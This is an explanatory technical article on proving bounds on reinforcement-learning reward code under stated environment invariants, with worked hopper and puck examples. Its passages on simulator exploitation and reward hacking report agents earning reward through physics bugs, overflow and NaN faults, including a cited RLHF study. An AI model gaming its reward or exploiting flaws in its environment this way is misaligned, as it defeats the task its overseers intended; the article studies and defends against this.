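# Assume-guarantee reasoning about reward functions under stated environment invariants

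## Reward code, simulators and what a static analysis can prove

Assume-guarantee reasoning about reward functions is a way of checking the code that scores a learning agent. In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the controller of a simulated robot, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and the code computes that reward from what happens in the simulation. An engineer who wants to know how large the reward can get could analyse the code over every possible input. Alternatively, the engineer could first state some facts about the environment, for instance that no joint turns past its limit or that solid bodies do not overlap, and analyse the code only where those facts hold. The facts are the assumption, and the resulting limit on the reward is the guarantee. This guarantee is often much tighter than any that could be proved over all inputs, but it no longer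 applies if any of the facts is false.

### The training loop

Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes one turn of the loop between agent and environment as Sₜ → Aₜ → (Rₜ₊₁, Sₜ₊₁). At time t, the agent takes action Aₜ in state Sₜ, and the environment returns a reward Rₜ₊₁ and a new state Sₜ₊₁. For a simulated robot, the state is mostly a list of positions and velocities. A physics engine computes the next state in small time increments called physics steps, which typically last a few milliseconds each. One action of the agent spans several physics steps.

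Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which the agent picks actions, to raise the discounted return:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. If γ is below 1 and no single reward exceeds a positive number B, called an upper reward bound, the return cannot exceed B/(1 − γ), which is 100B when γ = 0.99. Without an upper reward bound, the return has no upper limit either, and the reward from one unusual step can outweigh the rewards from all the other steps in an episode.

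### Reward functions are programs

Textbooks write the reward as a function r(s, a, s′) of the old state, the action and the new state. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) points out that somebody has to program this function, even for an agent in the real world, and that learning algorithms usually treat the finished program as a black box. The paper gives the learning algorithm access to the program's internals to make learning faster. A static analysis, which reasons about a program without running it, needs the same access.

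Gymnasium's *Hopper*, a standard practice task, is a small example. The hopper is a simulated one-legged robot with three motorised hinges, and its job is to hop forward. It earns 1 point for every step on which it is "healthy", which roughly means upright. It also earns its forward speed in metres per second: the code subtracts the torso's position before the action from its position afterwards and divides by the time between, 0.008 seconds, or four physics steps. Finally it loses a thousandth of the sum of its squared motor commands. With the names shortened, the default reward comes to one line:

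```
reward = healthy + (x_after - x_before) / 0.008 - 0.001 * (a1*a1 + a2*a2 + a3*a3)
```

People used to write all such lines by hand. *Eureka* (2023) recast reward design as a problem for language models. Every part of the task is available as code, and the model has to write reward code that makes an agent trained on it score as high as possible on a separate measure of success. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) traces this work from Text2Reward, which refined generated code with human feedback, through *Eureka* to systems that use tree search or inspect the source code. The instructions can be brief. In *MLREF* (2026), the prompt tells the model to use "useful variables from the environment as inputs" and to keep the code compatible with TorchScript, a compilable subset of Python.

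Checks on LLM-generated reward code tend to test whether it runs. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) execute each generated function in a sandbox on dummy inputs and, if it crashes, ask the model again up to three times. This check doesn't establish what values the function can return during training. It would also miss the faults they found most often, which were "reward flooding", where bonuses pile up without the agent finishing the task, and misreadings of what the environment's variables mean. They look for these faults after a short training run, for example by flagging a mean reward above 0.5 alongside a success rate below 0.2, a rule they describe as a heuristic. Their functions also carry a small memory from one step to the next, which a static analysis would have to treat as an input.

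### Why an exact answer is out of reach

Whether reward code can ever return more than B is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for all code. By Rice's theorem (1953), the same is true of every nontrivial question about the input and output of programs. Møller and Schwartzbach (2025), in *Static Program Analysis*, give a short argument that carries over to rewards. Reward code could set the reward to 1, simulate some other program, and raise the reward to a million if that program halts. An analyser that could always tell whether the reward stays at 1 could also tell whether an arbitrary program halts, and Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this.

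Møller and Schwartzbach prove a similar impossibility for programs that always finish, so it does not help that reward code seldom hangs. Even code without loops can be difficult to analyze. Their example program reads three integers and reports whether their cubes add up to 42. Whether it could ever report "true" was an open problem from 1954 until 2019, and the answer took more than a million hours of computing.

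Real reward code works on numbers of fixed size, so a computer could in principle try every input to a function like the hopper's, but there are far too many to try in practice. A single 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion possible values, and the hopper's state contains twelve of them. It is also hard to know which inputs ever occur. A reachable state is one that the environment can get into from its starting states by some sequence of actions, and Zuleger (2012) notes in lecture slides that the reachable states of programs in general are not computable.

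### Covering more than can happen

A static analysis can prove the absence of errors without being exact, provided it errs only by considering too many executions. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* contrasts this with testing, which examines a subset of the possible executions and can miss an error. Abstract interpretation, the theory behind much of static analysis, examines a superset chosen so that a computer can handle it. If the superset contains no error, neither do the real executions. If it does contain one, the error may belong to an execution that never happens, in which case the warning is a false alarm.

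An analysis of rewards is sound if it never calls a bound safe when some allowed input breaks it. (Møller and Schwartzbach note that people also call a testing tool sound when every error it reports is genuine, which is nearly the reverse.) Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an analyser that returns "maybe" for every bound is sound. The hard part is returning "safe" for as many of the safe bounds as possible. Cousot holds that any automatic method covering all programs must produce some false alarms, though *Abstract Interpretation* reports that industry has used analysers with very few or none for particular families of programs and properties. Reward code for simulated robots might be such a family, because it is short and mostly arithmetic.

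Interval arithmetic is the simplest sound method. It replaces each variable by a lowest and a highest value and pushes the pairs through the code:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] / k = [a/k, b/k] for a positive constant k

Take the hopper's line. The healthy term lies in [0, 1]. Each motor command lies in [−1, 1], so each square lies in [0, 1] and the whole penalty in [0, 0.003]. That leaves the speed. Gymnasium declares the torso's position as anything from minus to plus infinity, so the difference of two positions has no limit, and neither does the reward. Now suppose the analyst states that the torso never averages more than 5 metres per second over a step, in either direction. The speed term then lies in [−5, 5], and the rules give

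[0, 1] + [−5, 5] − [0, 0.003] = [−5.003, 6].

The 5 is illustrative but reasonable. Gymnasium's target score is 3,800 points over 1,000 steps, or 3.8 per step, which corresponds to about 2.8 metres per second.

The usefulness of the bound depends heavily on which fact the analyst assumes. If the analyst assumes only that the track runs from 0 to 100 metres, the difference of positions lies in [−100, 100], and dividing by 0.008 gives a speed of up to 12,500 metres per second. This bound is sound but useless, because plain intervals don't capture that the two positions belong to the same torso a moment apart. A similar but smaller loss of precision occurs in the penalty. An analyser that reads `a1*a1` as a product of two unrelated numbers puts it in [−1, 1], and the upper bound, still sound, rises from 6 to 6.003.

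A bound can also be correct when the reward code is wrong. According to Gymnasium's version notes, the hopper used to receive its healthy reward on every step, even when it was not healthy. The interval for that term is [0, 1] with or without the bug.

### All inputs, allowed states, reachable states

The hopper example involves three sets of states, and much of the disagreement over reward analysis comes from mixing them up.

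*All inputs* are whatever the code will accept. For the hopper that includes a torso a light year down the track.

Environment invariants are statements that the analyst assumes are true of every state or step, such as "the torso averages at most 5 metres per second". *Allowed states* are the inputs that satisfy these invariants. An analysis that assumes the invariants covers only the allowed states.

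*Reachable states* are those the simulator can produce, including any that result from its faults. A state that no physical hopper could enter is still reachable if some sequence of actions leads the simulator to it.

Every reachable state on which the reward code runs is among all inputs, so a bound over all inputs needs no further argument. The reachable states lie within the allowed states only if the invariants are true of the simulator. When they are, the largest rewards line up in order:

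max over reachable states ≤ max over allowed states ≤ max over all inputs

The invariants will usually allow some states that never occur, such as a hopper hanging motionless in mid-air, so a bound can be loose even when the invariants are true. When an invariant is false, the first inequality can fail. Suppose a fault in the collision code throws the torso one metre forward within a single action. The speed term for that step is 1/0.008, or 125, as much as the hopper would earn in 33 steps at the target score. The arithmetic behind the bound of 6 is correct, but the bound does not apply to that step.

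Some protections that look like invariants do not bound the reward. Gymnasium clips the velocities the agent observes to between −10 and 10, but the reward code uses positions, so the clipping does not limit the reward. By default, the environment also ends the episode when a velocity or joint angle leaves the range from −100 to 100, but only after the step has happened. According to the documentation, only the healthy term depends on the robot's health, so the forward term for that step still counts.

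### Two kinds of alarm

A static alarm is a warning produced by analysing the code before training, such as "the forward term has no upper limit". It is a false alarm if no reachable state triggers the fault. A runtime alarm comes from a monitor, which is code that checks the states of a running simulation against the invariants. If the torso moves ten centimetres in one action, the monitor computes a speed of 12.5 metres per second and raises the alarm.

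Static and runtime alarms can be false in different ways. A static alarm concerns an event that might happen, and the analyst can dismiss it only by finding a reason why the event cannot happen. A runtime alarm concerns an event that did happen in the simulation. If the monitor sensibly tolerates rounding and similar small errors, the event itself is seldom in doubt, but its cause is. As a sign that the agent is exploiting the simulator, a runtime alarm is false if the agent isn't doing so. For example, an untrained agent acting at random may trigger the same fault and gain nothing from it. Adding an invariant to the assumption suppresses static alarms and gives the monitor another condition to check.

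### Simulator exploitation and the Sims creatures

Simulator exploitation occurs when an agent gains reward through behaviour that the simulator permits by error and the intended world would not. The best-known early case predates modern reinforcement learning and comes from Karl Sims's 1994 work on simulated creatures made of connected blocks. Their bodies and controllers evolved together under selection for swimming, walking or jumping, with a fitness score in place of the return. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection Sims co-authored, describes what went wrong along the way.

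The simulator had two faults. It first used Euler's method, which extrapolates motion in a straight line from the start of each time step. This worked for ordinary movement, but errors added up when movement was fast, and some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, gaining energy from the errors and moving through the water at high speed. The jumpers exploited a bug in the code for detecting and resolving collisions. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air. Sims patched both faults, and the creatures then evolved ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics.

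Nick Cheney's soft robots later gained energy from another kind of collision fault. His simulator took longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Small creatures evolved, and their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, an overlap of solid bodies called penetration. The engine pushed the cells back out, which gave the robots free energy to drift across the floor.

Another of Sims's failures came from what the score rewarded, not from the physics. When he selected for ground speed, evolution at first produced tall, rigid creatures that simply fell over. The simulation conserved energy, and no invariant of the kind discussed here would have failed, so a monitor would not have caught the problem.

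In Robert Feldt's 1997 experiment on braking aircraft, however, some evolved controllers produced forces so large that the number overflowed and came out as zero, which earned a perfect score for gentle braking. A limit on the final score would not have caught this, because a perfect score is within bounds.

Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions for being striking, so the collection shows that such things happen but not how often. Later examples include OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, which also found faults in their physics engine. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) add 26 accounts from across machine learning. They distinguish gaming the training signal from breaking the environment's intended constraints, though they acknowledge that their categories overlap.

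An engineer who needs to check reward code has three options. The first is to bound the reward over all inputs, so that the bound holds whatever the simulator does. The second, assume-guarantee reasoning, is to bound the reward only over the states that the invariants allow, and to monitor those invariants throughout training. The third is to skip the proof about the reward code and instead repair the simulator and check how the trained agent behaves.

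## The case for bounding the reward over every input

A reward bound that assumes nothing about the environment holds even if the simulator has bugs that nobody has found yet.

Cousot and Cousot (2002), in *Modular Static Program Analysis*, call the general technique worst-case separate analysis. It analyses each part of a program by treating everything outside that part as unknown. One advantage is that after an edit, only the edited part needs a fresh analysis before the results are combined again. An engineer can therefore update the physics engine or change the robot's body and keep the old reward bound, provided the reward code stays the same. A bound that rests on invariants would need a new argument that the invariants still hold. Cousot and Cousot also note that the worst-case analysis is "often too imprecise".

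### States that the designers ruled out

Training favors whatever raises the score, so it may lead to states that ordinary motion would never reach. Dharna and colleagues observe that people playing a game follow common-sense limits as well as the implemented ones, whereas an agent has to follow only the implemented ones. They describe a simulated humanoid that Batra and colleagues trained to walk in as many different ways as possible. The researchers measured the share of time each foot spent on the ground and thought a share of zero was unreachable. They then removed the rule that ended an episode when the torso dropped too low. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along on its hips, with both feet in the air almost all the time. The researchers were wrong about which states were reachable, even though the physics engine may have worked perfectly.

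Ruling out states is even harder when the simulator is a neural network. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of the video game Doom, and it found a way of moving that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming, which does not work in the real game. They explained that an agent can do well in a learned model by visiting states far from the model's training data, where the model is wrong.

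The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket shows the danger of dismissing static alarms on physical grounds. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), engineers had examined every operation in the rocket's inertial reference software that could raise an exception, and found seven variables at risk of an error during conversion from floating point to integer. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below its 80% target. They reasoned that these three were either "physically limited" or had a large safety margin. About 37 seconds into the flight, the conversion of one of the three failed. The software shut the processor down after any exception, and the backup unit ran the same software, so the rocket lost its guidance and broke up.

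The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of its specification. The Board found no justification in the source code for leaving the variables unprotected. It also blamed the decision to stop the processor, so the false assumption was not the only cause. Still, the analysis had produced a correct warning, and the engineers had dismissed it because of an invariant that nobody checked against Ariane 5.

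### A puck with an infinite bound

Suppose an agent moves a puck that weighs 1 kg. The puck has height z in metres and speed v in metres per second, and the reward code favours high, fast pucks:

```
reward = z + 0.5 * v
```

Nothing in this line limits the reward. The largest finite 64-bit floating-point number is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. If z and v are both 1.7 × 10³⁰⁸, the sum exceeds that number and the computer returns infinity. The upper reward bound over all inputs is therefore infinite, even if the analyst considers only finite inputs. (Facts about the puck's energy would give a finite bound, but an all-input analysis may not use them.)

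The inputs may also include NaN ("not a number"). *FlowFPX* (2024), which presents tools for debugging such values, explains that the IEEE 754 floating-point standard reserves them for operations with no generally acceptable result, such as 0/0. If z is NaN, so is the reward. The puck's code can also produce a NaN when z is plus infinity and v is minus infinity. A speed should never be negative, but that is also a fact about the environment.

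A single NaN reward can turn an agent's parameters into NaNs. The return at each step adds up all the later rewards, so the return at every earlier step of the episode becomes NaN. If the learning algorithm averages over a batch that contains one of these returns, the average is NaN, and an update based on it can corrupt the parameters. A check for large rewards, such as `reward > 10`, won't catch the NaN because the comparison is false.

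### Faults that show up without a simulator

For the puck, the analysis yields only one rather obvious warning. Longer reward code gives it more to find:

- **Division by zero.** A bonus of `1 / distance` becomes infinite when a gripper is exactly on its target.
- **Overflow.** `exp(v)` exceeds the 64-bit range once v passes about 709. In the 32-bit arithmetic common on graphics processors, the limit is about 88.7, which a fast object could reach.
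- **Roots of negative numbers.** If c is the cosine of an angle, `sqrt(1 - c*c)` looks safe, but rounding can leave c slightly above 1, and the result is then NaN.
- **Unbounded terms.** In the puck's `z`, no operation fails, but the reward can be as large as the input.

Plain Python stops with an error at the division, the exponential and the root, while NumPy and PyTorch normally return infinity or NaN and continue.

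Lehman and colleagues recount how an optimiser found a gap of this sort. William Punch and a group of physicists used digital evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scoring each one with the physicists' own well-tested energy model. The search put all the atoms at the same point. An analysis over all inputs would have had to consider atoms at zero distance, however absurd that seemed to the physicists. They patched the model, but the search found another edge case, and they ended the collaboration.

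Extreme values can also come from the reward code. In *Where Should Physics Enter a Molecular Crystal Generator?* (2026), the reward code used −1,000,000 as a placeholder for the force and stress of invalid structures. The training method then standardised the scores in each group by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of 16, one such placeholder would put the other 15 scores at about 0.26 each. Two structures whose raw scores differed by 1 would end up about four millionths apart. The share of structures that passed plausibility checks fell from 89.3% to 41.5% in three epochs. A second bug, which could give rejected structures the maximum positive signal, contributed to the fall. With both bugs fixed, the share reached 93.46% by the fourth epoch. An interval analysis would have shown the −1,000,000 in the reward's range without requiring any knowledge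 of crystals.

Sound methods for finding numerical faults exist. Miné's *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors* adapts abstract interpretation to IEEE 754 arithmetic to prove that overflows and invalid operations cannot occur. *Correct Approximation of IEEE 754 Floating-Point Arithmetic for Program Verification* (2019) extends interval reasoning to infinities and signed zeros under every rounding mode. However, some processors calculate with extra digits and round when they store the result, so a tiny number can pass the test `d > 0` and then become zero. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* explains that, to remain sound, an analyser may then have to treat "less than" as "less than or equal to", so the test no longer rules out a division by zero.

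Checks that take less work than a proof are already in use on code written by language models. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) runs 29 static checks on generated control code. Two of them cover unguarded divisions and NaN risk, and three cover outputs outside their permitted ranges. These checks look for patterns in the code's syntax and don't prove a bound. One of the security checks raised false warnings because it did not recognise names defined inside nested helper functions.

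### Clipping the reward

A crude way to fix an infinite bound is to clip the reward, replacing any value above a cap with the cap and any value below a floor with the floor. With a discount factor of 0.99, clipping the puck's reward to between −10 and 10 keeps the return at or below 1,000, whatever the simulator does.

NaN needs separate treatment. In Python, `min(reward, 10)` returns NaN when the reward is NaN, but `min(10, reward)` returns 10, so the second version gives the agent the maximum reward for breaking the simulation. The clipped bound holds unconditionally only if the code tests for NaN explicitly, and the value it substitutes should not give the agent an incentive to produce NaN.

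Reward clipping became well known through DQN, an algorithm that learned to play Atari games. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that DQN clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 because scores varied too much between games for one learning step size to work for all of them. Clipping also kept the agent from telling large rewards from small ones. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this as a radical change of objective, because if every nonzero reward is larger than 1, the agent maximises how often it scores rather than how much. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), this makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve, but results across Atari tend to be good because many games reward frequent scoring anyway.

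Removing reward clipping does not always improve results. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), the sizes of the learning updates ranged over more than six orders of magnitude without clipping and almost four with it. The paper introduced Pop-Art, which reduced this range to less than two by rescaling the learning targets instead of clipping the reward. Performance was still worse in some games with unclipped rewards, because the task had changed. Pop-Art helps the learning algorithm cope with large rewards but does not bound the reward itself. The clipping in PPO, a common training algorithm, restricts how much an update gains from changing the probability of an action (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), so it does not bound the reward either.

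Some evidence suggests that a cap can discourage exploitation as well as keep computed values within range. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) trained language models against a learned score of human preferences and found that a lower ceiling on the reward substantially reduced reward hacking. It recommends a curve that rises quickly and then levels off gradually, which preserves some differences between high rewards. On a computer, rounding eventually makes even this kind of curve flat. In 64-bit arithmetic, for example, tanh returns exactly 1 for any input above about 20.

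With a cap of 10, a stationary puck earns the same reward at 12 metres as at 400 metres. If a collision fault puts the puck at 400 metres, the training log shows an ordinary 10 instead of a spike that might have alerted an engineer. Logging the unclipped reward as well would easily solve this, but it would not remove the incentive to exploit the fault. If playing as intended earns 2 points per step, an exploit that earns 10 is still five times better. Choosing the cap also requires a guess about normal rewards. A bad guess distorts learning but, unlike a false invariant, doesn't break the bound.

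### Reward interfaces

In *Reward Interfaces with Best-Effort Implementations*, Dewes and Dimitrova (2026) also place no restrictions on the outside world, but they weaken the guarantee. They study how to design systems from communicating components, and their reward scores a component's whole run, not one step of training. In their main example, a system must relay two kinds of message. The system scores 1 if only one kind arrives and is relayed correctly, ½ if both kinds arrive and are relayed in order, and ¼ if both arrive and are relayed in reverse order. If no message arrives, it scores 0, so no design can guarantee a positive score. Dewes and Dimitrova instead require the system to score as high as the incoming messages allow.

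Formally, a reward interface is a pair (A, F). A is an interface automaton, a finite-state description of what the component may send and receive at each point. F is a partial function that assigns a real number or −∞ to sequences of visible actions. The remaining definitions build on this pair:

- A sequence of inputs is *(F, v)-hopeful* if some complete sequence with exactly those inputs scores at least v.
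- A component is *good enough* for F if, for every possible score v and every (F, v)-hopeful input sequence, all its runs on those inputs score at least v.
- A *best-effort implementation* of (A, F) is good enough for F and also refines A, meaning roughly that it accepts every input A accepts and adds no new outputs.

The automaton must accept every external input in every state. It may still refuse inputs from other components of the same system, so assumptions about those components are still allowed.

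Dewes and Dimitrova prove that an implementation of a refined interface also implements the original, and that replacing a component with a refined one preserves compatibility. They also prove that if two automata are compatible, teams can build the components separately and the combination will be good enough for a reward function that takes the worst case over all such pairs. When F has finitely many values and is described by automata, checking a given implementation takes polynomial time, deciding whether any implementation exists takes exponential time, and checking compatibility with a given overall reward takes doubly exponential time. These algorithms don't extend to discounted sums, the form of the return in reinforcement learning.

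The framework would not bound the puck's reward, because it constrains the component and leaves F unchanged. But its idea of requiring less where the environment allows less still applies.

### Warnings about states that never occur

Most warnings from an all-input analysis probably concern states that no simulation will produce, such as a puck 10³⁰⁸ metres up. Das, Lahiri and colleagues (2015) similarly report in *Angelic Verification* that checking ordinary software against an unconstrained environment gives many uninteresting false alarms, which put people off using the tool. Their tool suppresses a warning if it can find a simple, plausible assumption that would remove it, as long as that assumption doesn't exclude behaviour the user expects. On their small demonstration program, the tool examined six possible failures and reported two, one of which was a definite bug.

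For the puck, such a tool could suppress the warning by assuming that z and v stay below some modest number. That is reasonable if the aim is to show a programmer the most likely bugs first. But a collision fault could make the assumption false, and nobody has proved that it holds in the simulator.

Simulation software also guards against some of these states. *Simulation*, in the documentation of the widely used physics engine MuJoCo, describes checks on positions, velocities and accelerations at every step, with an automatic reset if any value is invalid or too large. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which trains simulated animal bodies, ends an episode when a NaN appears in the simulation state. mjlab's *NaN Guard* can save the states leading up to a NaN or infinity during robot training. It can also end the affected episodes, but the documentation calls this "a band-aid, not a cure". If grasping an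 object causes the NaNs, for example, the agent never gets far enough to learn to grasp.

A reset can inflate the reward. Suppose a hopper has drifted 5 metres backwards when MuJoCo resets it to its starting position in the middle of an action. The reward code counts the jump as forward speed and gives a reward of 5/0.008, or 625 points.

Warnings about NaNs and sudden jumps deserve attention, even if warnings about astronomical heights don't. The all-input analysis can't distinguish the two kinds. It reports an infinite bound for the puck whether the simulator is sound or faulty, and the only remedy within the analysis is to guess a cap.

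## The case for bounding the reward under stated invariants

A puck cannot climb to 10³⁰⁸ metres unless something supplies the energy. Suppose a 1 kg puck starts at rest on the floor and the agent's launcher can give it at most 50 joules during an episode. By conservation of energy, the puck's kinetic and potential energy never total more than 50 J, so it never rises above about 5.1 metres. Assume-guarantee reasoning states these assumptions as conditions on the reward bound, which makes the bound finite without anyone guessing a cap.

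### The contract

A contract has the form A ⇒ G, which means that if the assumption A holds, so does the guarantee G. For the puck, A is "the energy is at most 50 J" and G is "the reward is at most B", where B is the bound the analysis has to find.

Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, turned this idea into a general theory. They had carmakers and aircraft manufacturers in mind, whose suppliers build parts separately and need to know who is responsible for what. In their theory, a run is a record of every variable's value over time. M is the set of runs that a component can produce, A the set of runs that meet the assumption, and G the set that meets the guarantee. The component satisfies the contract when

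M ∩ A ⊆ G.

An equivalent condition is M ∩ (A ∩ ¬G) = ∅, where ¬G is the set of all runs outside G, which means that no run of the component meets the assumption and breaks the guarantee. For reward code, checking this condition means searching for an input that satisfies every invariant and produces a reward above B. If a solver can prove that no such input exists, the contract holds.

*Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018), a 277-page monograph, has since expanded the theory. But the definition has hardly changed, and *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) still uses it.

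### Origins in concurrent programming

The idea comes from earlier work on programs that run at the same time and share memory. When a program runs alone, a variable keeps its value until the program changes it, but when programs share memory, another program may change it first. Jones (1983), in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, therefore added two statements to a program's specification. A rely-condition describes the interference the program may face from others, and a guarantee-condition limits the interference it may cause.

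One of Jones's example problems is to find the first array element that has some property. Suppose two processes split the search and share a variable that holds the lowest position found so far. Each process can rely on the other never to raise that variable, provided it never does so itself.

Jones's conditions relate one state to the next, and reward code often needs assumptions of this kind. For example, the hopper's limit of 5 metres per second means that the torso moves at most 0.04 metres between the states before and after an action.

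Earlier methods proved each finished program correct separately, then checked that the programs did not invalidate one another's proofs. Jones wanted to avoid this late check because a failure could reveal a false assumption that people had already built on. To make this possible, each program's guarantee-condition must imply the rely-conditions of all the programs that run in parallel with it, as *Restructuring a concurrent refinement algebra* (2024) explains.

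Reward analysis usually lacks this protection. The simulator takes the place of the neighbouring program, and normally nobody has proved that it keeps the invariants. If someone did, the composition rule of Benveniste and colleagues would let the simulator's guarantee discharge the assumption. The reward bound would then depend only on the assumptions in that proof, such as limits on the motor commands.

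Without that proof, the engineer has to check the assumption while the simulation runs. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, faced the same difficulty with software whose environment is unknown until someone deploys it. They extended the specification to

(A ⇒ G) and (not A ⇒ alarm).

Writing the assumption down also helps when the environment changes. An explicit assumption would have given the Ariane 5 team something to check against the new rocket's trajectory, although they would still have had to do the check.

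### The bound at each step

A guarantee of the form "if A always holds, the reward never exceeds B" would be of little use in training, since a violation in the last step of an episode would void it for all the earlier steps as well. The contract for reward code therefore works step by step:

*If A has held at every step up to and including t, the reward at step t is at most B.*

If the invariants first fail at step 900, the first 899 rewards still lie within the bound.

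Jonsson and Tsay, in *Assumption/Guarantee Specifications in Linear-Time Temporal Logic*, credit the stepwise form to Misra and Chandy, who needed it for systems that depend on each other. Suppose one system guarantees M if E holds, and another guarantees E if M holds. It doesn't follow that E and M hold, because both could be false. Misra and Chandy instead required each system to keep its guarantee through the current state if its environment had kept the assumption through the previous state. Both guarantees then hold at the start, and at every later step each holds because the other has held up to the step before.

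*Open Systems in TLA* illustrates the problem with two variables, c and d, that both start at 0. One process repeatedly copies d into c, and we can let the other copy c into d. Each process keeps its variable at 0 if the other does, so both variables stay at 0 forever. The same reasoning fails for guarantees that something will eventually happen. Each process also guarantees that its variable will settle at 1 if the other one does, yet neither variable ever changes. A reward bound guarantees that something never happens, so induction over steps is safe.

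Reward code does not need Misra and Chandy's one-step delay. It computes the reward at step t from a state that already exists, so the assumption can cover step t too. The reasoning is usually not circular either, because the invariants are supposed to hold whatever reward the agent receives. A possible exception is a NaN reward, which can corrupt the agent's parameters and lead to NaN motor commands and then a NaN state. Keeping the rewards finite therefore helps keep the invariants true.

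The words "at every step up to" matter when reward code has a memory. In Jones's approach, once the environment breaks a rely-condition, the program may do anything from then on, but the bound on reward code without memory applies again as soon as the inputs satisfy A again. Suppose instead that the code remembers the puck's greatest height so far and rewards it for that. If a collision fault puts the puck at 400 metres for a single step, the 400 stays in memory and inflates every later reward, even after the invariants hold again. The engineer should then distrust the rewards until the memory resets, usually at the end of the episode.

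A bound on each reward also gives a bound on the return. If A holds for all T steps of an episode, then

G₀ ≤ B + γB + γ²B + … + γᵀ⁻¹B.

Call the right-hand side S. Multiplying it by γ shifts every term one place along, so S − γS leaves only the first term minus the one that drops off the end, B − γᵀB. Dividing by 1 − γ gives

G₀ ≤ B(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

Without discounting (γ = 1), the bound is BT. If the invariants first fail at step k + 1, the same formula with k in place of T bounds the agent's total reward before the failure. The contract does not bound reward from step k + 1 onward.

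### How the invariants enter the analysis

Joint limits are the easiest invariants to use, because they are already intervals. Suppose an elbow's angle q stays between 0 and 2.5 radians, and the reward code contains the term `1 / (3 - q)`. Without this limit, the code can divide by zero at q = 3. With it, the denominator lies in [0.5, 3] and the term cannot exceed 2. A tolerance of 0.1 radians on the limit lowers the smallest denominator to 0.4 and raises the bound to 2.5. A tolerance of 0.5 radians makes division by zero possible again.

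**Non-penetration** is the invariant d ≥ 0, or d ≥ −ε with a tolerance of ε, where d is the signed distance between two bodies. The signed distance is positive when the bodies are apart, zero when they touch, and negative when they overlap. For two balls, it is the distance between their centres minus the sum of their radii.

An invariant that solid bodies don't overlap can bound the `1 / distance` bonus for moving a gripper towards its target. If the fingertip is a ball with a radius of 1 cm and the target is a solid ball with a radius of 4 cm, their centres are at least 0.05 metres apart. The bonus is then at most 20, or about 20.4 if the analyst allows an overlap of 1 mm. But if the target is only a marker in space, the fingertip can pass through it, and the static analyser's alarm about division by zero is genuine.

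An interval analysis can easily lose this invariant. Reward code typically computes the distance from three coordinate differences. Any one of them may be zero, for example when the fingertip is directly above the ball, so the interval for each difference contains zero. The analysis therefore includes the case where all three are zero at once. To prevent this, the analyst can attach the inequality to the computed distance or use a solver that handles the coordinates jointly.

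Conservation laws relate variables to one another. For example, suppose two 1 kg pucks slide on a frictionless table with a total momentum of 3 kg·m/s to the right, and the reward code returns `v1 + v2`, the sum of their rightward velocities. Given only that each velocity lies between −10 and 10 m/s, the analyser bounds the reward to [−20, 20]. Conservation of momentum fixes it at exactly 3, even while the pucks collide.

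Robots are seldom closed systems, so their conservation laws usually become inequalities. For example, the energy after a step is at most the energy before it plus the work the motors do, because friction can only lower the total.

### Two finite bounds for the puck

The puck's reward is `z + 0.5 * v`. With a mass of 1 kg and gravity of 9.81 m/s², the assumption consists of two invariants:

- 9.81z + v²/2 ≤ 50 (the energy limit, in joules)
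- z ≥ 0 (the puck stays above the floor)

If z is the height of the puck's underside, it is also the signed distance from the floor, so z ≥ 0 is a non-penetration condition.

An interval analysis treats height and speed separately. Since v²/2 is never negative, 9.81z is at most 50, which gives z ≤ 5.10. Since z is never negative, v²/2 is at most 50, which gives v ≤ 10. The reward is therefore at most 5.10 + 5 = 10.10. This bound is finite, but it corresponds to a puck 5.10 metres up and moving at 10 metres per second, which would have 100 J of energy, twice the limit.

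An analysis that keeps the relation between height and speed can do better. A square is never negative, so (v − 4.905)² ≥ 0, which rearranges to

v²/2 ≥ 4.905v − 12.03.

Replacing v²/2 in the energy limit with this smaller quantity gives

9.81z + 4.905v ≤ 62.03.

The left-hand side is exactly 9.81 times the reward, so the reward is at most 6.32. A puck at a height of 3.87 metres and a speed of 4.905 metres per second uses all 50 J and earns this much, so no smaller bound would be correct under the same assumption. At that speed, an extra joule adds the same reward whether it goes into height or speed. (To four decimals the bound is 6.3231, so a program that checks it should round up to 6.33.)

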